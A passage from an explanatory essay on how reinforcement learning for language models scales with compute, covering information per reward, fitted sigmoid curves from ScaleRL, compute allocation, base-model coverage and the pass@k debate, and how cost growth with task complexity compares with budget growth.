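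Craftax produced a different irregularity. The best network size normally increases with the computing budget, but Zheng and colleagues found that a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ calculations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. They think the cause is a change in what the programs were learning. At first the programs improved by fighting enemies on the opening level. Then they discovered the dungeon entrance, which earns more reward but lies behind a ring of stone, and stopped fighting because they could enter without doing so.

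A program that replaces one skill with another doesn't need a larger network to hold both. The smaller network had the advantage during this change because it used less computation per frame, so it could practise on more frames with the same total computation. The success rates for the two skills fit this explanation, but the researchers present it as a conjecture. They connect it to *ray interference*, a known problem in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

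Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law may not apply to every RL environment. They tested only one algorithm, so another might have avoided the problem. Their forecasts for Craftax worked partly because they had enough larger runs to recognise the irregularity and left the 10¹⁴ results out of the fits for the training settings. A developer limited to the smallest runs could not have known that the trend would reverse.

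## What more reinforcement learning buys in language models

In reinforcement learning (RL), a language model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives an outcome reward, whereas in text prediction it gets the right answer at every token. Toby Ord argues that this difference makes RL an extremely inefficient way to train leading models. Other researchers have measured how fast scores rise as developers spend more on RL.

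### How much one attempt can teach

Information theory measures in *bits* what a learner gains from a message. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely beforehand. In the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord compares how many bits per token each stage of training offers.

A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 100,000. Since 2¹⁶ is 65,536, each next token in the training text gives an untrained model about 16 bits of information. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to only a few once it also uses the preceding text. Ord estimates 3 bits per token for most of the text-prediction stage and checks this figure against GPT-4. Its roughly 10¹² parameters can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which again gives 3 bits per token.

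A reward for success or failure carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, RL provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than text prediction. Ord guesses that a model writes a million tokens for a programming task that takes a person an hour and a half, in which case RL provides 3 million times less.

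A model gets the full bit only when it succeeds half the time. If it nearly always fails, one more failure tells it almost nothing. For a chance of success p, the average information in one reward is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table compares this with −log₂ p, the information a model gains from seeing a right answer that it would have given with probability p:

| Chance of success | Bits from one graded attempt | Bits from seeing the right answer |
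|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore needs about 12 attempts to gain one bit, or about 124,000 tokens if each attempt takes 10,000. But a developer doesn't have to hit a 50% success rate exactly. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that each attempt carries 0.81 bits when two out of eight succeed, and 0.54 bits when only one does.

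If the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps in a task, the information per attempt falls almost as fast. But if a curriculum or a better base model keeps the success rate near 50%, each attempt still yields about one bit, and the tokens needed per bit grow only linearly with the attempt's length. A bit from a million-token attempt then takes 100 times as many tokens as one from a 10,000-token attempt. Self-play kept game programs near 50% automatically, because an equally strong opponent wins about half the time.

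### What a bit is worth

Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he points out that the bits differ in value. Much of what a model learns from predicting text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is of little use. Reinforcement learning tells the model whether an attempt succeeded, which is nearly always relevant to the task.

A few bits can also make a large difference to a score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) considers a researcher who trains eight versions of a model and keeps the best. The choice conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one.

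Something similar can happen inside a model during RL. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers before and after RL on mathematics. On one programming problem, the base model used three strategies in 16 attempts, while the trained model used an efficient one based on binary search every time. Picking one strategy out of three takes at most 1.6 bits of information.

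Bits are this valuable only when good candidates already exist. The best of eight bad models is still bad, and a reward can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries.

Counting bits also doesn't show how quickly the computation needed for further improvement grows. If each RL token provided 1/30,000 as much information as a text token throughout training, RL would need 30,000 times as many tokens for every gain. On a chart of scores against the logarithm of computation, the curve would shift to the right without becoming flatter. It would become flatter if the information per token fell during training, which can happen when answers get longer. Suppose their length grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far. Total computation then grows as the square of the number of attempts, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many attempts. If scores rise with the logarithm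 of the number of attempts, the longer answers alone halve the slope.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure the curve directly. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU.) Most of their experiments trained a model with eight billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. Its average success rate followed an S-shaped curve, or *sigmoid*:

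R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute used so far, R(C) is the success rate at that point, and R₀ is the success rate before RL. The other three quantities describe the training method:

- A is the *ceiling*, the success rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL.
- C_mid is the *midpoint*, the amount of computation that produces half of the total gain.
- B is the *slope*, which determines how sharply the curve rises around the midpoint.

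For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the next 50,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a slope of 1.7. The measured success rates stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted performance well up to 45,000.

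On the fitted curve, the eight-billion-parameter model makes 21% of its total gain in the first 5,000 GPU-hours, 80% in 25,000, 93% in 50,000 and 98% in 100,000. The second 50,000 GPU-hours add only about 5%. Even near the ceiling, the computation needed doesn't grow exponentially if we measure progress by the remaining shortfall. Well past the midpoint, each doubling of computation divides the shortfall by about 2^1.7, or 3.2. But with this model, method and set of problems, no amount of computation gets past the ceiling.

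The prediction covered only a doubling of computation, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The result also depends on choosing the right type of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for text prediction, to data from the same 50,000 GPU-hours, the estimated ceiling was 100%.

### What moved the ceiling

The ceiling depends on the training method. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. In their set-up, some machines generate answers and others update the model, and the two groups calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to these differences, and the extra precision reduces them. A developer who missed this fault might have concluded that RL could not raise the model's score above 52%.

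The formula that turns rewards into updates also mattered. The earlier formula, DAPO, limits how strongly an update can favour any one token, and changing that limit moved the ceiling. Two newer formulas, CISPO and GSPO, reached substantially higher ceilings. Khatri and colleagues chose CISPO because GSPO sometimes collapsed partway through training.

They combined the best settings into a method called ScaleRL and then varied the scale of the training:

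| Version of ScaleRL | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling, but reaching the midpoint took more than four times as much compute. The standard version would therefore have looked better in a short trial, despite its lower ceiling. The larger model had the highest ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

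Other choices mostly affected speed. Three ways of rescaling rewards before an update gave similar results. A system called PipelineRL cuts idle time by letting the machines that generate answers keep working while others update the model. According to the paper's main text, this mainly made training faster and left the ceiling about the same, but according to an appendix, it also changed the ceiling.

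Whether a feature changes the ceiling or only the speed also depends on the rest of the method, since a feature that greatly helps an unstable method may add little to one that other features have already made stable. When Khatri and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the finished ScaleRL, the ceilings stayed within the margin of error, about two percentage points. Going back to the DAPO formula lowered the slope from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. With the other features in place, even the extra precision made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one.

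### Straight lines beyond the data

Some developers instead describe their results as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs" over thousands of steps.

The two descriptions are hard to tell apart over a limited range of computation. On a sigmoid with a slope of 1.7, a tenfold increase in computation centred on the midpoint produces about 75% of the total gain, and the next tenfold increase produces 12%. Two developers could therefore report very different returns from the same method if they measured different parts of the curve.

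Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both the sigmoid and the straight line on two versions of their Qwen3 model, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. They fitted the curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other began to level off as the sigmoid predicted.

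Both curves predicted scores well in mathematics, the training subject, but their forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tests, where scores varied more. A smooth curve in the training subject is therefore weak evidence of how much the same computation will improve scores in other subjects.

### Easy problems and hard problems

A total for RL compute doesn't show how the developer spent it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied the division of a fixed budget in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. They counted computation in attempts:

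total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

If the total number of attempts is fixed, doubling the attempts per problem means halving the number of updates or the number of problems per update. Cheng, Xie and colleagues compared an easy set of problems, which the starting model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, with a hard set, which it solved at most once in 16 attempts.

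On both sets, larger budgets favoured more attempts per problem. On the easy set, the best number levelled off at about 512, and 2,048 attempts per problem gave no further benefit. On the hard set it levelled off sooner, and 512 attempts gave a lower final score than fewer attempts did. This is surprising, because rare successes seem to require more attempts. The researchers explain that many of the extra attempts go to problems the model never solves. Making fewer attempts per problem leaves room in the budget for more updates, which improve the model on the hard problems it can already sometimes solve.

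On easy problems, more attempts mainly made the model more reliable, so it more often got all four test answers right. On hard problems, they mainly increased the number of problems the model solved at least once in four tries. On an even harder set, where the starting model had failed all 128 attempts, larger groups increased the number of problems solved at least once but lowered the average score.

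Training on one problem can also undo progress on another. The model's success rate on some of the easy problems fell from at least 30% to near zero. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly. Training only on very hard problems made the model unable to solve many easier ones it could solve before. Mixing in easy problems largely prevented this and only slightly reduced performance on the hard ones.

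The number of different problems limits what extra computation can achieve. With 6,000 easy problems, the score kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With only 500, the score peaked at 256 attempts, and at 512 the model fit its training problems too closely and did worse on new ones. A developer who adds computation without adding problems may reach a plateau that has little to do with the difficulty of the task.

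Scoring the answers can also use part of the compute budget. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided RL compute into writing answers, scoring them and updating the model. When simple rules scored the answers, rewards in their experiments were highest if about 72% of the budget went to updates. When a seven-billion-parameter model scored them, the best share for updates was about 44%, because scoring took up part of the total. The study is small, and on a later test of 500 problems, the best version for each kind of reward scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, a spread smaller than the sampling error of about two points on each score. Still, it shows why two runs with the same total compute may not be comparable.

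### What OpenAI's charts imply

The best-known estimate of RL's returns in leading models comes from charts that OpenAI published. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compares two of them for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. One plots the model's AIME score against the logarithm of RL compute, and the other against the logarithm of inference compute. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

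Ord reads the RL line as half as steep as the inference line. The same gain therefore takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute, or a factor of 10,000 for RL compared with 100 for inference. The end points of the RL line give a somewhat smaller factor. They show a gain of 33 points per 100-fold increase, so a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute. A later chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, 60 points would take about 7,400 times as much.

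Ord offers two further comparisons. o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. This fits Ord's ratio, since √10 is about 3.2. On two other tests, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL compute GPT-5 used, and Ord only infers that it was ten times as much as o3, so this comparison is consistent with the ratio but can't confirm it.

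Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match the improvement from one numbered GPT model to the next. Each step up to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute for training on text prediction. Citing Jones's Hex experiment and an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, Ord assumes that 100 times more of this training improves performance as much as about 1,000 times more inference. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement, the step would take 1,000² = 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

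The Hex experiment gives a smaller figure. There, ten times more training saved about 15 times as much computation during play, so 100 times more training is worth 15² = 225 times more inference, not 1,000. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000, a twentieth of Ord's estimate. Because the calculation multiplies exponents, small changes in its inputs have large effects:

| Steepness of the RL line compared with the inference line | Inference worth 100 times more training | RL compute for one GPT-sized step |
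|---|---|---|
| Half, as Ord estimates | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Half | 225 times, from Hex | About 50,000 times |
| 0.55, from the end points of the o1 charts | 225 times | About 19,000 times |
| Equal | 225 times | 225 times |

Even 19,000 is a very large factor. But each row depends on applying a relationship from a board game to language models and using the slope on one mathematics test as a guide to general ability. The table is better evidence of how uncertain the estimate is than of what a GPT-sized step would take.

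### Why the slope may not last

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, letting it do so often takes less computation than training it further. But Epoch AI doubts the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis of the o1 charts and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a handful of points. Details that outsiders can't see also often affect such trends.

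Better methods can also make the line steeper. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL has more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older method, in Khatri and colleagues' results. If the RL line on OpenAI's charts became twice as steep, it would match the slope of the inference line, and 100 times more RL would improve performance as much as 100 times more inference. Khatri and colleagues used far less computation than OpenAI, so the improvement may not carry over. Epoch AI still thinks some improvement is likely, because OpenAI had little reason to use RL efficiently when it was a small part of the cost of training o1 and o3.

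Comparing RL with inference also leaves out tasks that a model can't do without more RL, no matter how much inference it uses. Epoch AI and Ord largely agree that RL makes these tasks possible by teaching the model to make good use of longer reasoning. In one comparison that Ord describes, RL improved the answers somewhat at a fixed length, but most of the gain came from letting the model write about 30 times as much.

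The slope depends on the base model too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of text-prediction training and RL. The more games a model had trained on before RL, the more its puzzle score rose with each tenfold increase in RL compute. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern when they started RL from 14 points in that training, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

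More text prediction therefore raises both the starting score and the return on RL. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of computation to use for RL grew with total computation, from 5% to 32% for one small chess model. These results come from models far smaller than o1, and the pattern weakened on easy puzzles, where strong models already scored near the maximum. Still, they give a reason not to assume that o1's slope will hold for later base models.

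### Points on a test and steps in difficulty

Most of these curves show results on a fixed set of problems as computation increases. But the pessimists' first premise is about what happens when tasks get harder and the standard of success stays the same. On a sigmoid, this corresponds to how far the midpoint moves when a harder set of problems replaces an easier one.

Suppose the midpoint for ten-step problems is 1,000 GPU-hours. If the midpoint grows as the square of the number of steps, it is 4,000 GPU-hours for 20-step problems. If it doubles with each added step, it is about a million. The curve for ten-step problems is the same in both cases, so we couldn't determine which is true from that curve alone, even if we measured it perfectly.

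A test that mixes easy and hard problems doesn't settle the matter either. In the o1 and o3 charts, each tenfold increase in RL compute lets the model solve about 16 more problems in every 100. How much harder these are than the previous 16 depends on which problems the test writers chose. If they had chosen mostly problems of similar difficulty, the same model would have shown a much steeper line.

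When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, the midpoint was about 2,900 GPU-hours for mathematics and 1,700 for code. These numbers also can't show how the compute needed grows with complexity, because the two sets of problems share no scale of difficulty.

The proofs of increasing depth that Wang and colleagues used do have such a scale, and the amount of RL needed grew as a power of the depth. They repeated one version of the experiment with several RL algorithms, and the growth followed a power law every time, with exponents from 1.65 to 2.05. At those rates, a proof ten times as deep takes 45 times as much training with the best algorithm and 112 times as much with the worst.

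## Starting from a trained model instead of from nothing

The model that learned those proofs could already read English and apply a simple rule before RL began. The pessimists leave out this head start when they treat each harder task as a search that begins with random actions. A 100-token answer drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is one of about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings, far too many to search. But a language model that gives each token of a correct answer a probability of 95% will write that answer about once in 170 attempts.

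### How often the starting model succeeds

A model's *coverage* of a task is the probability it already gives to good solutions. If this probability is p, the model needs about 1/p attempts to get its first reward, so the number of wrong answers and the length of the solution matter only through their effect on p. RL may therefore need fewer attempts to get started on a long proof in a familiar style than on a three-step puzzle in a notation the model has never seen.

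Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turned this idea into a theorem. They define the coverage coefficient as

C = the largest value of π\*(y) / π₀(y) over all problems and answers y

where π₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, and π\*(y) is its probability under the best policy, with a penalty for straying from the base model. If the best policy gives an answer 80% of the time and the base model gives it 0.1% of the time, C is at least 800. A large C means poor coverage.

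Foster and colleagues count two costs separately, the answers that the model writes and the answers that a checker scores. The number of scored answers can stay polynomial even when coverage is poor. The number of written answers can't. They prove that on some tasks every algorithm of the kind they consider has to draw at least about

min(C, e^(1/(2β)))

answers from the model, unless it has at least an eighth of all possible answers scored. Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the task must have enough features. C can never exceed e^(1/β) in these tasks. The bound rises with C up to the square root of that maximum and stays constant beyond it. The proof hides one good answer that the base model rarely gives. An algorithm can keep drawing answers until that one turns up, or it can search through the model's possible settings, which takes a number of draws exponential in the number of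 features.

They also give an algorithm in which the number of answers written grows only in proportion to C. It draws many answers from the base model but has the checker score only those that differ enough from the ones already scored. This would help most where checking is expensive, such as when each answer needs a laboratory test.

Coverage of a whole answer can still get exponentially worse with length. If the best policy gives each token of a 100-token answer twice the probability that the base model does, C is 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole answer but only 2 for each token. Foster and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about the best policy, the running time of an algorithm that explores token by token depends on the per-token C. Their proofs cover a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, much like training just the last layer of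 a network.

According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), pretraining a model to predict the next token in text implicitly improves its coverage, and coverage predicts later success better than the prediction error that developers usually report.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early in pre-training a model can be switched to RL. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied RL to each copy. For the copy saved after only four billion tokens, RL raised the success rate on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. These figures exclude the runs on early copies that failed to improve at all. In general, the more problems a copy could solve in repeated attempts before RL, the more it could solve afterwards.

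On competition mathematics, which was harder, gains from RL depended more on the content of the training text than on the size of the model. A model with four billion parameters started with higher scores than the small model but gained no more from RL. Adding ten billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's training text greatly increased its gains from RL.

### Where larger models stop helping

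Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of size over a wider range. They applied RL to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems ordered from easy to hard, and tested them on 500 others. For a model with N parameters trained on D problems, the failure rate was roughly proportional to D^(−k), where

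k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

A larger k means that the model learns more from the same data. K is the highest value that k can approach, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. For the base models, a fit to the sizes up to 32 billion gave K = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion, and it predicted the results of the 72-billion-parameter model well. The last column of this table follows from those constants:

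| Parameters | Success rate after RL | Fall in failures from ten times the training problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 7.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 33.8% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 54.0% | 22% |
| 72 billion | 60.7% | 26% |

Larger models thus performed better at the start and improved faster, but most of the gain in learning speed came before 32 billion parameters. By the same formula, even an infinitely large model would cut its failures by only 31% for each tenfold increase in data. Larger models also need more computation per training step, so with equal computing budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model could take more steps and was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first.

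These are power laws, though some are extremely steep. If the lines continued, halving the failure rate would take about 190 times as many problems for the largest model and about two million times as many for the seven-billion-parameter model. The data cover a far smaller range, and the researchers found that an S-shaped curve, like the one Khatri and colleagues used, also fits their results.

Training up to 25 times on a smaller set of problems worked about as well as training once on a proportionally larger set, but 100 repetitions caused overfitting. Llama 3 models followed the same formula, but with a lower limit on k.

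### Supplying the first successes

A developer can raise coverage for a problem by showing the model how to solve it. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) label a problem unsolvable if the model succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts. They train the model to imitate several worked solutions to each of these problems, then measure its success rate again. Once the rate passes 5%, they switch to RL and give the model more attempts at problems on which training stalls.

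They first tried this on a single competition problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed in all 4,096 attempts. A larger model, QwQ-32B, supplied 50 correct solutions. After training to imitate them, the small model succeeded in 7 of 512 attempts. Fifty steps of RL, with 512 attempts in each, then raised its success rate to 80%. To check whether it had memorised the answer, the researchers wrote eight versions of the problem with different numbers. The model solved some of these before further training, and 80 more steps raised its success rate on them above 80%. It had learned a method that worked for one family of problems, a narrower skill than solving competition problems in general.

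The main experiment used a model with only half a billion parameters and about 4,700 problems in combinatorics and probability. The model's success rate on new problems from the same source rose from 2.6% to 14.2%. When it imitated several solutions per problem without RL, its success rate was 4.3%. When it imitated the same total number of solutions, one for each of a larger set of problems, and then underwent ordinary RL, the rate was 5.6%. The worked solutions therefore helped mainly by giving RL something to reinforce.

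### Whether RL adds abilities

If RL can reinforce only what a model already does, the base model sets a limit that no amount of RL can pass. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a limit using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k for a large k gives an idea of what the model can do at all.

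They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained versions were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up and passed them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In a separate run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

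An example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. Within 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second. If RL raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 drops from 96% to 50%.

To check whether the base models' success at large k came from lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that a base model solved, at least one answer had valid reasoning. The results were similar in programming, where a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

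The ProRL paper argues in response that RL can extend a model's abilities if training lasts long enough. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) notes that ProRL's gains came on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do badly. The earlier study by Yue and colleagues mostly tested subjects that pretraining covers well, so both findings can be right.

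Zhang and colleagues tested this by controlling all of their models' training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL to problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' results. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the RL training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gains disappeared when the RL training problems were too easy or too hard for the model.

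Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows how abruptly RL can go from useless to effective. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying them in turn to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The models then had to carry out sequences of two to four operations that used both. This table gives success rates before and after RL:

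| Examples of combined operations before RL | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three models performed each individual operation almost perfectly. Multiplying those accuracies would predict near-certain success on short sequences, yet without examples that combined operations, every model failed all its attempts on the test problems. The Gemma model still improved with RL because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 *training* problems at least once in 64 attempts. After 100 combined examples, RL raised the share of problems that the Qwen3 model solved within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%, so it did more than make existing successes reliable.

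Bansal and colleagues offer another explanation for the fall in pass@k. In their experiments, RL applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RL applied after the model had imitated worked solutions raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. They conclude that the imitation stage narrows the model. That can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, since their mathematics models went straight from text prediction to RL. Yue and colleagues' base models also often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models, so a test that stops at 32 could miss the narrowing.

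Solutions from a stronger model can extend the limit of what a model can solve when they are for problems near that limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near it, trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then applied RL to a wider set. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

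Part of the dispute is therefore settled. On familiar tasks, RL mostly makes a model more reliable, though the model sometimes stops finding some rare solutions. RL can also teach new combinations of known skills, as long as some attempts succeed during training. The rest of the dispute is partly a matter of definition, because a finite number of attempts can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. A model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts can solve it in principle, but if RL raised that rate to one in two, someone using the model would reasonably call it a new ability.

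### Learning that carries over

The head start can also come from practice on other tasks instead of from text. In 2023 DeepMind described AdA (Adaptive Agent), which it had trained with RL on a vast range of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. On tasks it had never seen, AdA improved within a few minutes of play, about as quickly as people did. Its weights stayed fixed while it played. It improved by using its memory of earlier attempts, which it had learned to do in training. AdA needed little practice on a new task because DeepMind had already trained it on so many others.

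*Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) reported using RL to train a four-billion-parameter language model on sets of only 100 to 500 problems in counting, graphs and spatial reasoning. Training on easy problems improved the model's results on harder ones of the same kind. Training on a mix of difficulties worked better, achieving the same result with as few as a fifth of the examples, although the mixed sets also differed from the easy ones in other ways.

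Transfer between subjects was much weaker. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but barely changed scores in programming and science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The small model in *CoScale-RL* improved at combinatorics but not measurably on a general reasoning test. A developer who wants RL to help in a new subject will therefore probably need tasks from that subject and a base model that has some knowledge of it.

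### What pretraining does to the growth curve

Suppose an untrained system has a 50% chance of getting each step of a task right, so its chance of success halves with every added step. It needs about a million attempts for its first success on a 20-step task. Pretraining could make success 1,000 times more likely at every length, which would reduce this to about 1,000 attempts. Each added step would still double the number, so a million attempts would be enough for a task of only about 30 steps. If pretraining instead raised the chance of getting each step right to 90%, the 20-step task would take about eight attempts, and each added step would increase that number by only 11%.

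For familiar material, pretraining lowers the rate at which costs grow. An untrained network picks the right token about once in 50,000 tries. In Motwani and colleagues' arithmetic chains, a pretrained model's accuracy fell by only about half for each added problem, even though each problem takes many tokens to solve. Tan and colleagues' larger models also learned faster from each new problem, as did Shen and colleagues' chess models that were pretrained on more games.

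As long as per-step reliability stays fixed, growth is still exponential, even at a lower rate. In Motwani and colleagues' theory, a curriculum can make the growth polynomial, but only if the system has a reasonable chance of getting each new step right from the start. Pretraining can provide that chance, so pretraining and a curriculum together weaken the pessimists' first premise more than either does alone.

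Starting from a trained model moves some of the computation to pretraining, but it can also reduce the total. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation after their initial pretraining. Splitting it between RL and further text prediction on well-chosen problems gave results 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using it all for RL. Using most of it for text prediction gave the best single-attempt results on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems benefited from a larger share of RL.

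Developers can also reuse one pretrained model for thousands of tasks, so each task accounts for only a small part of the pretraining computation. People did much of the searching before any computer was involved. A textbook proof, for example, records the result of someone's trial and error without the failed attempts, and estimates of training computation don't include that work.

Without relevant text or demonstrations, most of these savings disappear. Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining text consisted of two-operation problems set in a second kind of story. When these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the text, later RL failed to transfer the model's skills to the new kind of story. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The examples could be simple, but there had to be enough of them, and 1% of a ten-billion-token collection can be as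 much as 100 million tokens.

Worked solutions aren't always available. Chen and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both used a stronger model as the teacher, but a leading model has no teacher for a problem that nobody has solved. The remaining options are easier versions of the task, partial credit, or a simulator fast enough to make learning from scratch practical, as in Go. If none of these is possible, the model may still produce a solution by chance often enough for RL to reinforce it, provided the solution is made of familiar steps. But if the solution depends on a step the model almost never takes, RL requires the same search as it would with an untrained system.

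## What the cost curves imply for progress toward general intelligence

If each harder task costs seven times as much as the last, developers can take on the next one once they can afford seven times as much. The pessimists' third premise is that budgets and efficiency will grow too slowly to cover these increases. Testing this premise requires comparing how fast costs rise with task complexity to how fast budgets and efficiency grow over time.

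### How fast complexity can rise

Suppose that each unit of complexity multiplies the cost of training by k, and that the *effective compute* developers can afford grows by a factor of g each year. Effective compute is the computation they use multiplied by the gains from better methods. Doubling the chips and halving the computation a method needs would together multiply it by four. In one year, developers can therefore add n units of complexity, where

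kⁿ = g, so n = ln g / ln k

In Hex, each added row multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about 7. If g is 10, then n = 2.30/1.95 ≈ 1.18, so a laboratory with just enough computation for perfect play on a 9×9 board would add a little over one row a year. If the factor of 7 held, it would reach the 19×19 board after about eight and a half years. That board would need 280 million times as much computation as the 9×9 board, but progress would stay steady because the available computation would grow exponentially with time, just as the required computation grows exponentially with complexity.

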